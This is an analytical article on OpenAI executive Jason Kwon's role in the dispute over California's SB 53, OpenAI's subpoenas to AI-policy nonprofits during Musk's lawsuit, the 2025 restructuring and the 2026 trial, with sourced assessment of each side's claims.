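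Lehane called this "harmonizing" the rules. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a detailed critique by nomadsvagabonds, argues that it was substitution. Harmonized rules use the same definitions and avoid duplicate paperwork, but each government can still enforce its own. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company that had signed one document would no longer answer to California. The critique misquotes Lehane's letter in several places, but the distinction fits what he wrote. The distinction also matters in practice because the EU receives companies' safety plans privately, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs.

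### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. On 10 October Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, published his account of OpenAI's conduct. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, and Calvin had also worked on SB 1047 for another of its sponsors. He said OpenAI had tried to "gut the bill" by having its requirements waived for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. He also objected that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private communications about SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin had kept quiet until Newsom signed to avoid distracting from the bill. A LinkedIn post in which Lehane said OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53 helped persuade him to speak out.

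Kwon replied on X the same day: "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." He added that OpenAI had been among the first to sign the EU code and was still one of the few companies that tested models with the US and UK institutes. In a later post he again said that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53.

This is accurate as a description of OpenAI's formal position. The subject line of Kwon's 2024 letter ended with "OPPOSE", while Lehane's letter did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto. A California State Assembly committee analysis listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters and several trade groups among its opponents, but did not list OpenAI as either.

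But Calvin was closer to the truth about what OpenAI wanted. If legislators had accepted Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could have met California's requirements through agreements it had already made or announced. Kwon's phrase "comments for harmonization" doesn't convey that. Calvin's summary is a little imprecise, since he left out the EU code and Lehane asked for a formal safety agreement rather than "any evaluation work", but these differences matter much less than whether OpenAI was asking to harmonise the law or to be excused from it.

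Kwon's interviews add little to these posts. The description of *OpenAI CSO Jason Kwon*, his episode of the podcast Summation with Auren Hoffman, lists topics including shortages of computing and electric power, geopolitical competition, and bringing AI talent to the United States. His 2024 letter also discussed competition and talent, but the episode's description does not mention state or federal regulation of frontier models.

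### State and federal law in late 2026

New York and Illinois have now followed California. New York built its RAISE Act on SB 53, and Illinois then passed the first law to require outside safety audits, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

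Kwon's warning about a patchwork has therefore partly come true. Companies have to keep track of the differences between the three laws, but these look manageable so far because all three rely on published safety plans and incident reports. His prediction of an exodus looks weaker, since OpenAI still gave a San Francisco address when it wrote to Newsom in August 2026. This isn't a proper test, though, because SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

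In that August letter, OpenAI (2026) "strongly" supported SB 1119, a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. This is consistent with Kwon's 2024 statement that OpenAI would work with states on narrower AI laws and wanted only frontier safety left to the federal government.

Congress has still not passed a law on frontier safety. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. These proposals are much closer to the federal regime Kwon asked for than anything he could cite in 2024. But none would override stronger state laws, so even if one passed, OpenAI could still have to comply with state rules.

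## The subpoenas to nonprofits and the dispute over OpenAI's structure

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. In 2025 OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. It demanded Nathan Calvin's communications about SB 53, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with the bill. Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts that October.

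### The lawsuit and the power to demand documents

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, invested $38 million in its first years and left in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), his central accusation was that Altman and his deputy had turned to making money behind his back. In early 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before a trial, but offered to hear the core claims quickly and put the rest on hold.

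OpenAI countersued on 9 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had demanded control of the organisation in 2017 and 2018, or its absorption into Tesla, and quit when the other founders refused. It said that after ChatGPT succeeded without him, he "made it his project to take down OpenAI". It also called the $97.4 billion bid Musk's group made for the company in February 2025 a sham. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* that the judge let the counterclaims proceed. The counterclaims made Musk's campaign against OpenAI part of the case, so if he was secretly paying nonprofits to attack the company, that could be evidence.

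During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence, a lawyer for either side can send a third-party subpoena without asking a judge first. This is a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the suit. The material has to be relevant to the case and proportional to its needs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas restated this test in its *Order* (2026), in a separate suit that Musk's companies brought against Apple and OpenAI. Someone who thinks a demand for documents goes too far can object in writing and withhold the disputed material unless the side that sent the subpoena persuades a judge to order its release. A judge therefore sees the demands only if someone contests them, which favours whoever can afford more lawyers.

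### What OpenAI demanded, and from whom

In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) identified seven subpoena recipients: Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, but the other six had no part in it as far as published accounts show.

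Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Calvin received two subpoenas in early August, one for Encode and one for him personally. OpenAI sent Encode's subpoena to the group's corporate address, and a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, was away from home on 19 August when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email. His group had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit roots, and organised an open letter about the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures.

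Kwon himself published the nine requests to Encode, and thezvi transcribed them. Five concerned Musk or people OpenAI suspected of working with him. OpenAI asked about any role Musk had in founding Encode, any donations from him, and any involvement in an open letter to the company. It also asked about any contact or coordination with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. A sixth request covered Musk's February offer and any other bid for OpenAI.

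The other three requests had no such limit. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates, and for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and any change to it. It also asked for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any that showed Musk's involvement.

Johnston's subpoena included similar demands about funding and governance but did not mention SB 53. The Midas Project's main work was a report on OpenAI's governance, so the governance demand covered nearly everything the group had. Johnston said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of those former employees had talked to the group in confidence, and they had good reason to worry about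 OpenAI reading their messages, given the exit agreements the company had used until the year before.

LASST reportedly received requests about two more California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501, the latter of which might have prevented OpenAI's conversion. The SB 53 request is therefore hard to dismiss as a careless line in a single subpoena.

### Kwon's defence

Kwon replied to Calvin in a post on 10 October. When Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI for comment, the company referred the magazine to that post, so it also served as OpenAI's official answer.

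Kwon began with Encode's amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. He wrote that a third party that joins active litigation is "subject to standard legal processes". Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and then campaigned against the restructuring, replied that nonprofits file such briefs all the time and that subpoenaing them for it is highly unusual. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had also filed a brief, which is included in Law360's *Attached Documents*, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way.

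Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the recipients, but he had the stronger argument here. The brief gave OpenAI no new legal power over Encode, because a company can subpoena anyone who holds relevant evidence. It was at most a reason to be suspicious of Encode, and not a reason to subpoena LASST, the Midas Project or Ekō, which Page said had filed nothing.

Kwon addressed those groups in his second post, writing that after Musk sued, several organisations "ran campaigns backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure", and that this raised questions about funding and coordination. But people had plenty of reasons unrelated to Musk to oppose the restructuring. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people working on AI safety were sceptical of it. Kwon had also found it suspicious that a safety group would "side with Elon", but Page noted that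 all the groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk.

The question about Musk's money was fairer. Page himself accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to some information from third parties, provided the requests were narrow and well-founded. According to an article reposted by MEXC, Encode had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. That indirect link is a reason to ask, but it falls well short of showing that Musk controlled Encode.

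Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Johnston said he would have been happy to tell OpenAI "man I wish", and that his group's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI's representatives in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

None of this explains why OpenAI needed the names of all the other donors. Kwon complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, while Page said the amicus brief included funding information. They may both be right, if Encode disclosed who paid for the brief but not who paid for everything else. Even so, as Page argued, a company has no general right to know who funds its critics. OpenAI had already asked about funding from Musk, his companies and their intermediaries, and that request would have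 answered the question Kwon said he was asking.

Kwon had more trouble defending the request about SB 53. He said the subpoena was not about the bill, and that demands for "all" documents are standard and lawyers on each side then negotiate them down. American lawyers do often draft this way, but the problem was the subject of the request. OpenAI asked for documents about SB 53 "including" those about Musk, so the request was not limited to him. A request for only the documents about Musk's involvement in the bill would have been much smaller. OpenAI's lawyers clearly knew how to limit a request this way, because they did so elsewhere in the same list.

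Kwon also wrote that if Encode had no relevant information, it could "simply respond that way". That answer works for the questions about Musk but not for those about SB 53, because Encode had co-sponsored the bill and obviously had documents about it.

Kwon had a stronger defense of the use of a deputy. He said OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often deliver legal papers part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field that he was surprised enough to fist-bump the deputy and wish him a good night. The accounts conflict on how much warning Calvin had, but the subpoena's contents are much better evidence for his complaint than the deputy's visit, which does not show that OpenAI meant to frighten him.

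Finally, Kwon stressed that a subpoena was "not a separate legal action against Nathan or Encode" and carried no penalty. He was right that OpenAI had not sued either of them. But a court can punish people who ignore a subpoena without a good excuse, and responding to one is expensive. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests required extensive searches and that fighting them in court would cost just as much. He also found it "really hard" to see how Musk's supposed funding of the groups was relevant to the lawsuit. He was more sceptical about this than Page, and perhaps too sceptical given the counterclaims. He thought such tactics might suit a fight between giant companies but were "really oppressive" against small nonprofits, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

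Encode had three employees. Lawyers represented it for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas, but every insurer turned him down. At least one said this was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, stressed that he was speaking for himself and wrote that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He compared the episode with the exit agreements, which he called the company's most significant crisis. He concluded from them that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy".

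Not everyone thought OpenAI had set out to intimidate its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that it might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, though he doubted that this was any better. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" extremely hyperbolic. Lee's explanation is plausible, and Kwon's posts don't show who chose the recipients or drafted the requests. But Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and defended it again after reading the objections, without saying that the lawyers had gone too far.

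### What the court limited and what OpenAI obtained

By the time Kwon wrote, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes, had already restricted part of OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI had asked the court to order Meta to produce documents about Musk's offer, because Musk had tried to enlist Zuckerberg in it. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI. Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI had already received documents from both and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI disputed this (Malay Mail, 2025).

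At the end of August, the judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait for further discovery about Musk's offer to buy the company and any role Meta and Zuckerberg had in it, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The judge had earlier allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's attempts to acquire it. Field quotes the judge as reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

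Calvin fairly described this as a judge chastising OpenAI for its conduct in discovery generally. But it was not a ruling on his subpoena, and thezvi goes too far in using it against Kwon as if it were. The judge postponed one line of inquiry, which overlapped with OpenAI's requests to Encode about the offer and Meta. No court is known to have decided whether OpenAI could demand the documents about SB 53.

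OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute with a subpoena on 2 October, about five weeks after the ruling. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had received a personal subpoena in August. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre called the subpoenas "quite broad", so OpenAI does not seem to have become much more restrained. Kwon's posts did not mention the ruling.

OpenAI appears to have got very little from Encode. Calvin said that he sent an objection explaining why he would not provide his private communications, and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon described the exchanges between the lawyers as civil and said Calvin's side had denied having some materials and refused to provide others. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote, adding that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Neither man mentioned any attempt to enforce the subpoena in court. As of October 2025, Johnston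 also had not given OpenAI everything it wanted from him.

This undercuts Kwon's point about negotiation. If OpenAI never answered Calvin's objection, it neither narrowed its request for SB 53 documents nor fought for them. Perhaps its lawyers decided the documents weren't worth a hearing, or expected to lose.

### The restructuring and Kwon's views on the nonprofit

Most of the groups worried about who would control OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit became a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have lost its control over how OpenAI developed AI.

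OpenAI retreated from that plan in 2025. In his September *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, chairman Taylor (2025) promised that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the advocacy group Public Citizen still urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject the deal, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

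The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, after extracting 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics with which both Encode and LASST had worked, compares the result with the earlier arrangements:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
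| Nonprofit's control | Control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Approval of safety and security decisions; power to appoint and remove directors |
| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

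The coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. On paper, the nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

It is uncertain whether anyone will use this authority. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's board members also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. The warrant gives the nonprofit extra shares only if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which the coalition feared would reward speed over caution. The nonprofit also gave up its right to profits above the caps. Outsiders can't tell whether 26 percent was a good price without knowing the terms of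 the caps and the warrant.

Kwon has said little in public about any of this. He and Achiam explained the restructuring at an OpenAI Forum event that same week. According to OpenAI's write-up, Kwon talked about money and computing power. He said the change removed the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI and could decide whether OpenAI was "driving a lot of this technological change" or just one company among several. OpenAI also wrote that the business remains under the nonprofit's oversight, but did not attribute that to Kwon. Achiam talked about what the nonprofit could do with its new resources.

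On 6 April 2026, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to consider investigating "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. He wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). OpenAI also warned in the letter that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion in damages from the nonprofit, which would effectively cripple it (Varghese, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Asks State AGs to Probe Musk's 'Anti-Competitive Behavior'*, 2026).

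Kwon also told the attorneys general that Musk's court filings suggested they "did not thoroughly investigate" the restructuring, which was a shrewd point to make to two officials who had approved it. It also meant that Kwon was defending their agreements with OpenAI as a protection for its mission. But he was writing for the company three weeks before a trial, and the published passages are about protecting the nonprofit from Musk. They do not show how much power he thinks the nonprofit should have over OpenAI's own executives, which is what the critics were asking.

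### The trial

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. In January, the judge had said a jury must decide whether Altman promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours. On 18 May, they unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue, and they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW. It is unclear what became of OpenAI's counterclaims.

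According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI won by arguing that Musk had known about and supported plans for a for-profit business but waited to sue until OpenAI was a serious competitor to xAI. The Midas Project's list of donors and Encode's messages about SB 53 would not have helped OpenAI make that argument.

Kwon does not appear to have testified, though he may have given a deposition that neither side made public. The deciding question for the jury was what Musk knew by about 2021. Kwon joined OpenAI only that year, so he would have been a poor witness on that question.
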